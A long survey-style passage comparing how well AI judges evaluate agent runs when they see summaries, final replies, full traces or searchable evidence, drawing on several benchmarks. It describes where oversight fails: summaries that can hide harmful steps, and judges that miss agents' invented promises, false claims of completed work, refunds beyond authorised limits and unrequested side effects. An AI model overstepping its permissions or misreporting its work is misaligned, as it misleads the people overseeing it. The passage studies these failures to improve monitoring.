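Few published studies directly compare the same judge reading a written summary and reading the full trace, so what is lost in summarising has to be inferred from related experiments.

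Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic tested summaries of single interactions, but not the judgements people based on them. They had staff compare the summaries with the originals. The staff rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These figures are averages, so if one interaction in 100 contained a harmful step, a summariser could omit every such step and still describe the other 99 completely. The sample included deliberate attempts at misuse, which makes such an extreme result unlikely, but the averages don't show how many of the omissions were harmful steps.

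The combined reports are harder to check. Reviewers read a report first and, if it suggested misuse, opened the interactions it cited along with a random selection. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice. This review process exposes false alarms well, but it could easily miss a user whose report made harmful activity look innocent.

A coding experiment gives some reason to expect that summaries lose information. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* compares summaries of different agents' attempts at the same task by converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average distance was 0.143 between two successful runs and 0.163 between two failed ones. The average distance between a successful run and a failed one was only 0.005 greater than the mean of those two figures,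 so the summaries of successes and failures evidently had most of their content in common. A careful judge might still tell them apart, because one decisive sentence can change a verdict while barely changing the embedding.

There is also evidence that the original trace is not always the best thing to read. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 100 real coding sessions in which a developer had objected to a decision by the agent. They cut each session off before the objection and asked eight models to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. Each model read the original trace in one condition and, in the other, a version in which a program had grouped related requests, actions and responses while keeping the source text and its position in the trace.

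All eight models cited at least one of the key passages more often with the regrouped version, by 3 to 12 percentage points. With the original trace, three of the models had an average success rate of 66.7% in the shortest third of sessions and 42.2% in the longest third, where regrouping added 10.8 points. Longer sessions may be harder for other reasons, and a model could improve its score by citing more passages. Still, Sun and colleagues show that models overlook evidence in a trace that they can find when a program regroups the trace. This fits the earlier calculation for a judge with limited attention, but regrouping doesn't rewrite the evidence, so it avoids the main risk of a summary.

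A summary also helps when the judge would otherwise see only part of the record. *RealICU* (2026) tested this with intensive-care records. A model that read only the most recent part of a patient's record scored 0.459 for including an acute problem among its five suggestions, and 0.732 when it also had a summary of the earlier part. The experiment concerns patients rather than agents, but an evaluator who reads only the last 50 steps of a run similarly misses what happened earlier.

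The judge can often read the whole trace. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did so and matched human verdicts 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for independent human reviewers. Summarising traces of that size mainly saves money.

These results support using summaries to decide which traces to open, particularly if the summaries cite the steps behind each claim. They give much less support for clearing a run because its summary mentions no fault, since the summariser may have missed one.

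Errors in summaries matter more when developers train on them. In one method from *What and When to Distill* (2026), a judge reads a run and writes a short diagnosis. The diagnosis guides a "teacher" model whose behaviour the agent learns to copy. The judge must state whether the run succeeded, explain what went right or wrong and finish with a practical lesson. If it described the 50 refunds as a success and praised the agent for settling a late request, the lesson would encourage the agent to override the eligibility tool again.

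## How much does access to the full trace improve a judge?

Several teams have measured how much the full trace helps by showing judges different records of the same runs. Sometimes it adds almost nothing, and sometimes it takes a judge from guessing to detecting faults almost perfectly. The gain depends mainly on whether the fault shows up in any other record and on what the evaluator tells the judge to check.

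### Early tests on web and coding agents

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested how many screenshots a judge needs. Its agent carried out tasks on real websites, such as finding a price on Amazon, in at most 15 steps. The judge was GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can read images. It received the task, the agent's answer and either the last few screenshots or all of them, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The study compared GPT-4V's verdicts on 300 tasks with those of people who had seen every screenshot and action.

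| Screenshots the judge saw | Agreement with people | Kappa | Runs the judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 | 47.7% |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 | 55.3% |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 | 54.3% |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 | 58.3% |

When the judge saw all the screenshots, it agreed with people about as well as those people had agreed with one another before discussing their differences. It also judged more runs successful, probably because the proof of success was often on an earlier page.

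More screenshots don't always help. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that judges agreed with people less on longer runs, whether they received every screenshot or only the last one. When a judge received a selection of key screenshots, agreement stayed relatively high, even on runs of 80 steps. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 58% to 72% of verdicts when it read the raw screenshots, and on 89% to 97% when a separate step first extracted the relevant evidence. Agreement improved on both short and long runs.

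*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of judge on software written by three coding agents. One was a language model that read the material once. The other was an agent that could find and open the files it needed. Three people debated each of 365 requirements until they agreed on whether the software met it. The table gives the share of these verdicts that each judge matched.

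| Judge | Trace available | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Language model | Yes | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agent judge | No | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Agent judge | Yes | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |

Access to the trace improved the agent judge by about three points on two of the coding agents and made no difference on OpenHands. Being able to open the right files helped far more. When Zhuge and colleagues added components to the agent judge one at a time on OpenHands, agreement rose from 65.0% to 90.4% with tools for mapping, reading and locating files, then stayed flat when they added a tool for searching the trace. This is unsurprising, because many of the requirements concern the finished software, such as whether the program saves its images at a certain resolution.

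The language model's results on MetaGPT show why agreement can be a poor measure. MetaGPT met only 22% of the requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have matched people about 78% of the time. The model's 84.2% agreement is therefore weak evidence of skill, and the drop to 68.9% may partly mean that it stopped rejecting almost everything. Zhuge and colleagues also report a "judge shift" of 0.3 percentage points for the agent judge on OpenHands, which is the difference between the share of requirements the judge counted as met and the share people did. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, and the judge still disagreed with people on nearly 10% of individual requirements.

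A later benchmark, *AJ-Bench* (2026), also found that agent judges outperformed language models that only read the material, this time on 516 runs of search, data and computer-use tasks.

### Planted faults at the refund desk

Mohammadi planted faults in runs known to be correct, so no human verdicts were needed. A fixed script handled refund requests at the simulated support desk without error. A program then changed one step of a run and replayed it, so the tools returned what they really would have after that change. The program planted 50 faults of each of six types, and Mohammadi added 100 clean runs.

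Two judges used the same model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and received the same written procedure. The reply judge read only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Mohammadi told it not to report a fault just because it couldn't see the steps. The step judge read the whole trace and was told to check every step against the procedure.

Mohammadi could calculate paired discrimination for 251 of the 300 faults, whose unaltered versions were among the 100 clean runs.

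| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Reply judge: recall | Reply judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Issues a refund without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
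| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before refunding or passing on the case | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The first four types leave the reply unchanged, so the reply judge's recall of 34% to 76% came entirely from its tendency to flag certain kinds of reply. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund and 10 of 17 with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 in which the agent passed on a case because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Skipped eligibility checks before a refund occur only in runs that issue one, so those faults fell on replies that the judge tended to flag anyway.

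Two months later, Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software. The reply judge's recall on the four types fell to 20–26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero. The judge had never been able to find these faults, but a developer who tracked only recall might have thought it had become much worse at finding them.

Sorting faults by their consequences doesn't solve the problem. The reply judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or an unresolved case, but only 45% of the silent ones. These rates overstate how well it can detect serious faults from the reply. After pairing, they fall to 0.39 and 0.05, and all of the remaining discrimination comes from the two fault types that change the reply.

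The step judge caught every fault of the first four types and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. Without a language model, a simple program with eight rules, such as "no refund without a passed eligibility check", also caught every skipped check, invented product, wrong amount and early stop, with no false alarms. It missed all the redundant lookups and invented promises, which its rules didn't cover.

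The step judge missed most of the invented promises, even though the trace contained what it needed to reject them. The program had added one of four sentences to each reply, such as a promise that a courier would collect the item the next morning. The judge caught the sentence about a 10-euro voucher all eight times it appeared, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

In one case, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge found all six steps correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 39 of the 41 cases the judge missed, its explanation discussed the reply, according to a keyword search, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost and caught one fewer promise than a single verdict.

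### What the judge sees and what it looks for

The two judges had different instructions as well as different records, so their results alone can't show which difference mattered. Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations of record and instructions. The test now included the clean counterpart of every fault, which brought the number of clean runs to 141.

| What the judge reads | What it must do | False alarm rate | Paired discrimination: reply unchanged | Paired discrimination: reply changed |
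|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Full trace | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Full trace | Check each step | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When the judge could not see the agent's steps, telling it to check them did not help it detect faults that left the reply unchanged. Giving it the trace helped a great deal, even when it was asked to judge only the reply. With the trace and that instruction, it flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had issued without the check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 requests for an invented product and 6 of 50 redundant lookups. The last two faults don't affect the refund, and the judge apparently ignored many of them until Mohammadi told it to check every step.

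The trace made no measurable difference on faults that changed the reply. When the judge was instructed to check each step, paired discrimination was 0.49 without the trace and 0.53 with it, but the uncertainty is large enough that the trace may have slightly reduced discrimination. Neither instruction made the judge reliable at detecting invented promises. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool results might do better, as FaithDetector did on coding agents' reports, but Mohammadi did not test one.

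### How many flags would be correct?

Three-quarters of the runs in the first test were faulty, which is far more than most businesses would expect. To estimate how the judges would perform in ordinary use, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 runs contain a fault, in the same mix of types. The reply judge has a recall of 61% over all six types and a false alarm rate of 33%, so it would flag about 31 faulty runs and 314 clean ones:

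precision = 31 / (31 + 314) = 0.09

Only one flag in eleven would be correct. Picking runs at random would give a precision of 0.05.

The step judge has a recall of 86%, so it would flag about 43 of the 50 faulty runs. It raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs in the test, which would make its precision 1.00, but 100 runs are too few to establish this. A judge with a true false alarm rate of 3.6% would have about a 2.5% chance of flagging none of them, so Mohammadi gives 3.6% as the upper limit of the 95% interval. At that rate, the judge would flag 34 of the 950 clean runs, and its precision would be 0.55.

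| Judge | Faulty runs flagged, of 50 | Clean runs flagged, of 950 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply judge | 31 | 314 | 0.09 |
| Step judge, no false alarms | 43 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Majority of three step verdicts, 1% false alarms | 42 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Step judge, 3.6% false alarms | 43 | 34 | 0.55 |

When faults are rare, the number of clean runs in the test therefore matters as much as the number of planted faults. By the same calculation, showing that at least 90% of the step judge's flags are correct would require about 735 clean runs with no false alarms.

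### Planted faults and ordinary work

Mohammadi used small models and traces of only a few steps. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested stronger judges on longer traces in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and supplies training data. They built a judge called Sauron, which searches the trace and the end state for relevant evidence instead of reading everything.

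Sauron divides the work among several model calls. An investigator searches the trace and stored files with short queries, then proposes factual claims and cites a source for each. A verifier retrieves the cited passage and checks whether it supports the claim. When the investigator proposes a verdict, a final check accepts it only if the verified claims are sufficient. In one example, an agent had to write a report that included the user's February spending. It reported $1,147 for Amazon, but the account data in the trace showed $1,832.48, so Sauron concluded that the agent had failed the requirement to report the retrieved total.

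Sanayei and colleagues planted 13 types of fault in recordings of a personal-assistant agent, such as deleting a tool call or adding an email nobody had requested. They made 637 pairs of faulty and clean recordings. For each pair, a judge decided whether one stated criterion held, such as whether a particular call had succeeded. All the judges ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of them, Autorubric and Gandalf, don't normally receive the trace, so the researchers also tested versions that did.

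| Judge | Records it could use | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Reply | 0.51 | 0.68 | −0.17 |
| Autorubric with trace | Reply, trace | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Gandalf | Reply, end state | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Gandalf with trace | Reply, end state, trace | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Archipelago | Reply, changes to the state | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
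| Agent-as-a-Judge | Reply, end state, trace | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Sauron | Reply, end state, trace | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Access to the full trace greatly improved both judges, Autorubric and Gandalf, and more than half of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Without the trace, they often gave the wrong verdict on clean recordings, perhaps because they lacked proof that the agent had done what the criterion required.

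Some of Autorubric's gain may come from how verdicts were scored. Sanayei and colleagues counted a missing or undecided verdict as an error on both versions of a recording. A judge that declined to answer whenever it lacked the evidence would therefore score −1 on those pairs, while one that guessed would score about 0. Declining may be better in practice, because the evaluator then learns that the judge needs another record.

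The test also favors judges that read the trace, because many of the planted faults are visible only there. The criterion specifies which action to look for, a hint that an evaluator looking for unknown faults could not give. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to the trace and still raised false alarms on 42% of the clean recordings, but Zhuge and colleagues designed it to assess code, not personal assistance.

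The advantage was much smaller on ordinary work. Sanayei and colleagues took 100 tasks that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out, such as auditing a user's subscriptions. Human annotators had judged the agent against 2,586 criteria and found that it failed about 30% of them. The F1 scores below measure how well the judges identified these failures. Process criteria concern how the agent worked, such as which sources it consulted, and outcome criteria concern what it produced.

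| Judge | Trace available | F1: all criteria | F1: 411 process criteria | F1: 2,175 outcome criteria | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Yes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | No | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
| Archipelago | No | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | No | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 | $235 |

Gandalf, which did not see the trace, made 121 errors in 2,586 verdicts. Sauron, which did see it, made 65, and Autorubric, which read only the reply, made 688. On this kind of work, most of the useful evidence was evidently in the end state. Gandalf did well even on the process criteria, partly because some actions leave evidence in the files and partly because the agent's reply often indicates what it did, though the reply is reliable only if the agent is honest.

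Sauron's lead over Gandalf can't come entirely from the trace, because Sauron was also ahead on outcome criteria, which an evaluator can usually judge without seeing it. There was also little room for improvement. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed Sauron's 65 disagreements with the annotators and found that all but three were about how to interpret the criterion. For example, Sauron rejected a billing date of "May 22" because the criterion specified the year.

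Removing Sauron's tools for searching the trace, while keeping its budget the same, lowered its F1 from 0.96 to 0.81. This was the largest drop from any change tested. Preventing Sauron from verifying its claims lowered F1 by 0.03. The comparison is fair in that the judge was otherwise identical, but 354 of the 860 verdicts in this test came from the recordings with planted faults and their clean counterparts, so the loss on ordinary work alone would probably be smaller.

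Giving Sauron the whole trace, instead of letting it search, raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost. For traces of this length, typically about 50 recorded events, evaluators therefore have little reason to pay for a complete reading if the judge searches well. The exception was faults in which the agent performed an action too late. Sauron's paired discrimination on these faults was 0.69, its lowest on any type, while Autorubric reached 1.00 by reading the whole trace.

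These results come from one agent and one kind of work, and the team that built Sauron also built the tests. The team reduced the risk of bias by settling Sauron's design on a separate set of 50 tasks and running the other judges largely with their published settings. But those judges were not similarly adapted to personal-assistant work, so the differences between systems are less reliable than the effect of adding or removing the trace within one system.

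### When the trace and the end state conflict

Even with the trace, Gandalf and Autorubric failed badly on two types of planted fault. In one, Sanayei and colleagues changed a stored value so that it no longer matched what the agent had reported. In the other, they deleted a value that a tool claimed to have saved, as if a payment tool had reported a refund that the database never recorded.

| Judge | Records it could use | Stored value differs from the report | Tool reports a save that is missing from the state |
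|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Reply, end state, trace | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | Reply, changes to the state | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gandalf with trace | Reply, end state, trace | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Autorubric with trace | Reply, trace | −0.94 | −0.20 |

Autorubric could not have detected these faults because it had no access to the end state, and the trace looked equally successful in both versions. Guessing would have scored about zero, so Autorubric's −0.94 probably reflects the scoring rule, which counts declining to answer as an error on both recordings.

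Gandalf could have looked up the stored value, so its failure is more informative. Sanayei and colleagues observed that it explored the agent's files more without a trace, taking 140 seconds on average, compared with 66 seconds with one. The trace may have discouraged it from looking further. A judge that reads "saved successfully" in a tool result already has a plausible answer, and will find the error only if it also opens the file.

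Sauron's instructions tell the investigator to treat the end state as the authority on what exists, to use the trace for leads and for evidence of how the agent worked, and to look for contradictions between the two. Gandalf kept its standard instructions, so the experiment can't show how much better it would have done if it had been told to make the same comparison. Mohammadi's results suggest that such an instruction can matter a great deal, because the judge with the full trace missed most redundant lookups until its instructions covered them.

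### Faults that agents make on their own

Planted faults may be easier to detect than real ones. All of Mohammadi's clean runs follow the same six-step script, so any departure from it stands out. Mohammadi tested a rule that required the script's exact order of calls, and it caught all 50 redundant lookups and flagged none of the clean runs. But when the 14-billion-parameter model handled 60 refund requests itself, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other automatic checks, mostly because the agent had handed a case on more than once.

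The remaining 13 runs contained faults. In all of them the agent stopped too early, usually without passing on a request about an order that the shop had already refunded. Mohammadi gave all 60 runs to the reply judge and the step judge.

| Judge | Flagged, of 13 faulty runs | Flagged, of 47 other runs | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply judge | 11 | 18 | 0.46 |
| Step judge | 6 | 4 | 0.38 |

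The step judge had no clear advantage here. It had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops when Mohammadi reran it, but those runs replaced the agent's reply with a message that it was still looking into the matter. The real agent often looked up the order and then wrote as if it had settled the case, and the step judge accepted all seven such runs.

Thirteen faults are too few for a firm comparison, and the model was judging its own work. The automatic checks also can't detect redundant lookups or invented promises, so some of the 47 other runs may have contained faults. The step judge flagged four of those 47, and each included a repeated call. Still, another record could reveal the kind of real mistakes the agent made. A program that checked only whether the agent had issued the right refund or passed on the case would have caught 10 of the 13 without flagging any of the other 47.

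## Why do people and models still misjudge agents with the whole trace before them?

Mohammadi's step judge read every step of each run and still accepted most of the invented promises. The runs were only a few steps long, so length can't explain the errors. Other possible causes are misreading the request, overlooking a side effect and applying the wrong standard. Recent tests on computer-use agents, which look at screenshots, click and type, help separate these causes.

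### The right work for the wrong request

A run can be orderly and complete and still not do what the user asked. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,373 cases built around this problem. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions for desktop work and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other. In one failure, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, but the annotator draws a pentagon. The annotator then does the recolouring and export as requested, so a judge will find the fault only if it checks the shape.

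A judge can't do well on these cases just by recognising competent work. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction, the model Qwen 3.6 27B accepted about 99% of the recordings in both groups. Given the instruction and only the last screenshot, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 49%, no better than guessing. With the instruction and a log of clicks and typing, but no screenshots, it reached 58%.

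Lù and colleagues then had three models each judge every case eight times, and selected as hard the 528 cases on which at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct. The best judge on these cases, GPT-5.5, had a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, accepting 10% of the failures and rejecting 28% of the successes. Because people made the recordings, none contains the loops and crashes that often show that an agent is failing. The scores therefore measure performance on near misses, and a judge might do better on agents' failures in general.

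### Evidence buried in a long run

The typical recording has 121 steps, and the longest has 358. Lù and colleagues gave some judges the whole recording in one request and had others work as agents that could search the log and open screenshots.

| Judge on the hard set | How it read the recording | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
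| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 on both kinds of case, made little overall difference to Gemini and hurt Qwen. Qwen did worse only because it rejected more successes. It opened an average of just six screenshots per recording, so it may have rejected successful work because it hadn't found the proof. GPT-5.5 opened about twelve, still only a tenth of the screenshots in a typical recording.

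The choice of cases may exaggerate how much tools reduced Qwen's accuracy. The three models used to define the hard set were also judges with tools, and one was an earlier Qwen model, so the set probably contains many cases that mislead similar judges. On the 683 easier cases, tools lowered Qwen's balanced accuracy only from 96.0% to 93.6%, while raising GPT-5.5's from 84.4% to 92.6%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of searching. Judges that received everything at once saw shrunken screenshots, and Qwen saw them four to an image, which could hide small details. Qwen's score on the hard set also depended on the software that supplied the tools. It was 71.6% with Codex and 51.2% with OpenHands.

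In this benchmark, trace length alone explains little of the difficulty. The median hard case has 122 steps and the median easy one 118. A case may instead be hard because the decisive detail is small, or because a judge can easily mistake one requirement for another.

A developer can also decide in advance how a judge will look for evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, Microsoft's judge for web tasks. It turns the task into a list of criteria, then scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. It keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion and extracts the evidence from those.

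One task was to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The early screenshots, of magazine pages, show whether the agent chose the right product, and the later ones show whether it reached the checkout. If a judge ranked all the screenshots in a single list, shop pages might crowd out the magazine pages. Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion avoids this but takes many model calls, 65 in a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

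Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier judges, the one from *WebVoyager* and WebJudge from *An Illusion of Progress?*, on 140 runs that Microsoft's own annotators had labelled. WebJudge selects key screenshots for the task as a whole.

| Judge | Model | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
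| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it failed nearly a third of the successful ones. With their original models, WebVoyager's judge failed successful runs less often, and WebJudge did so about equally often. A newer model made both earlier judges stricter, but neither came close to the verifier's J, so the verifier's design evidently matters.

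It is less clear which part of the design produced the gain. The verifier differs from the other judges in its criteria, its scoring and how it selects screenshots, and Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain to better criteria. They also refined the verifier over 32 experiments on these same 140 runs, so the 1% may be too favourable. On a second set of 106 runs, it passed 8% of the failures.

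### Side effects nobody asked for

When an agent does everything the user requested and something more, a judge that checks the run against the instruction item by item will confirm each request but may miss the extra action. In one AgentHorizon case, the recording includes a post to a company's all-staff channel, which the paired instruction did not call for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

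Lù and colleagues asked judges to detect failures and name their type. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 77.7% of the runs that missed the main objective and 72.9% of those that misread a detail, but only 24.1% of those with a harmful side effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified 7.3% of the runs with a harmful side effect.

These figures understate how well judges detect runs with side effects, because a judge gets no credit if it rejects the run for a different reason. GPT-5.5 named the side effect in about 56 of 232 cases. But on the hard set alone, which contains 107 such cases, it accepted only about 30 failures of any type, so it must have rejected at least about 77 of the 107. It often rejected a run without identifying the side effect. That is enough for an evaluator who only wants to keep bad runs out of a training set, but not for one who wants to measure how often an agent causes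 harm.

Criteria written before the run can't list every unwanted action, so the Universal Verifier makes a separate pass over the trace to look for such actions. In one task, the user wanted to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part, but the agent put the part in the shopping cart. Rosset and colleagues don't report how the verifier performs without this pass.

The verifier found side effects at most about 20 times in 1,000 ordinary web runs. That count leaves out any it missed, but it suggests that side effects are far more common in AgentHorizon, where they make up more than a quarter of the failures, than in the runs an evaluator would normally see.

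### What counts as success?

Two judges can agree on what an agent did and still disagree on the verdict. Sanayei and colleagues found that Sauron read the criterion more strictly than the human annotators in 48 of their 65 disagreements. In 34 of those, it failed the agent over the literal wording or a single clause when the annotators thought the agent had satisfied the criterion overall. In the other 14, it counted an action as forbidden and the annotators did not.

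Even the people who write a task may leave its requirements unclear. In 850 AgentHorizon recordings, annotators carried out tasks they had designed themselves. Reviewers did not count 327 of these as successes because they could not resolve their doubts. Some of those doubts may have been about recording quality, but the number is large for annotators following their own instructions.

A model that writes its own criteria can add demands that the user never made. In one example from Rosset and colleagues, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

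Criteria can also penalize one mistake twice. Another agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducts points for the wrong choice but not for the lookup, which was reasonable given that choice. The run should still fail as a whole because the answer is wrong.

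The verifier therefore scores process and outcome apart. The outcome is a single verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is

process score = points earned / points available, counting only criteria that apply

An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page because it has no password can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A judge limited to one verdict must either mark the agent down for an obstacle it couldn't control or tell the user that unfinished work is done. Scoring process and outcome separately avoids this choice and helps developers see whether a run failed because of how the agent worked or despite it. For one agent built on GPT-5, the verifier judged the process good in 63.5% of runs on a set of web tasks and the outcome successful in 39.9%.

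Some requirements apply only sometimes. For example, a user might ask the agent for the price of a window seat if there is a direct flight. The verifier marks this criterion as conditional and leaves it out of the total if the screenshots show no direct flight.

### Lenient and strict judges

Judges using the same criteria can differ in how much proof they require. Rosset and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the criteria for the 140 runs, then had different models apply them.

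| Model applying the criteria | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 14% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12% | 14% | 0.74 |
| o3 | 7% | 20% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 28% | 0.72 |

GPT-4o was a worse judge than GPT-5.1. The other three separated good runs from bad about equally well and differed mainly in strictness. If 50 of 100 runs were successful, GPT-5.2 would pass 36 of them and no failures, while GPT-5.1 would pass 43 of them and 6 failures. A developer choosing examples for an agent to imitate might prefer GPT-5.2, since it would pass no bad runs. But someone measuring the agent's ability would get a success rate of 36% from GPT-5.2 and 49% from GPT-5.1, when the true rate is 50%.

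Such differences can change published scores. The WebVoyager benchmark's own judge gave an agent built on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 71.0%. Those runs have no human labels, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the first judge passing failed runs and how much from the second failing successful ones.

A strict judge of single steps can raise many false alarms. For *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists reviewed 1,131 error flags that models had raised in customer-service and coding runs, and decided that 287 of them (25%) should not have been raised. The reviewers agreed well with one another on the 15 runs that all three reviewed, but they were responding to a judge's explanations and might have decided differently without them.

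How often flags were mistaken depended heavily on the judge. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was wrong in 41% of its flags when set to reason briefly and in 16% when set to reason at length. Qwen3, the other judge, was wrong in 13%. But Qwen3 made 148 flags that were right about both the place and the reason, compared with 250 for GPT-OSS-120B at length, so it missed many errors that GPT-OSS-120B found. Pisupati and colleagues can't tell how many errors every judge missed, because the reviewers looked only at flagged steps.

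Some of this severity was likely because the judges were instructed to report any error, including unnecessary steps, and each judge saw only the trace up to the step in question. In one case, a judge objected to a reasonable intermediate step before the agent could finish the work.

### Recordings that don't settle the question

A recording may also leave out the decisive fact, such as whether the agent saved a corrected document. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets its judge mark each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The judge may use the agent's claim of completion as a lead, but not as proof.

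When the judge VeriCUA has only recordings to work from, it returns to its first impression if the evidence is inconclusive, which happened in 23% of runs on the web benchmark WebArena. Its accuracy was 87.2% on OSReward, a collection of computer-use runs labelled by people, but only 70.4% on the hard part. Three other judges using the same model scored between 57.4% and 65.7% on the hard part. A stronger model raised VeriCUA's accuracy there to 73.1%.

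In a separate test on three benchmarks, the judge could inspect the machine after the agent had finished. It declined to give a verdict on 18% to 30% of runs and judged 89% to 95% of the rest correctly. These are different tasks, and a judge that is allowed to skip cases will naturally score better on the ones it keeps.

The human labels may be wrong too. Sun and colleagues selected runs where VeriCUA's verdict gave reason to doubt the label, and had another model review them blind. It agreed with VeriCUA on 63% of them. That model could make the same mistakes as VeriCUA, so the figure doesn't establish how many labels were wrong. Rosset and colleagues had a person check 30 runs that another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, listed as successes, and the reviewer rejected 8. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and it chose one with a phone screenshot. A judge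 that rejected that run would have been marked wrong under the benchmark's label, even though the reviewer also rejected it.

### Finding the step that went wrong

To repair an agent, a developer needs to know where a run failed. TRAIL, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether judges can locate such failures. It contains 148 traces of real agents, with 1,987 steps in total. Annotators located 841 errors in these steps, nearly six per trace, and sorted them into 21 categories.

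In the latest results, Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with Gandalf and with TRAIL's judge, which reads each trace in a single pass. All three ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The traces came from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks.

| Judge | GAIA: faulty steps found | GAIA: step and category both right | SWE-bench Lite: faulty steps found | SWE-bench Lite: step and category both right |
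|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |
| Gandalf | 53% | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| TRAIL's judge | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |

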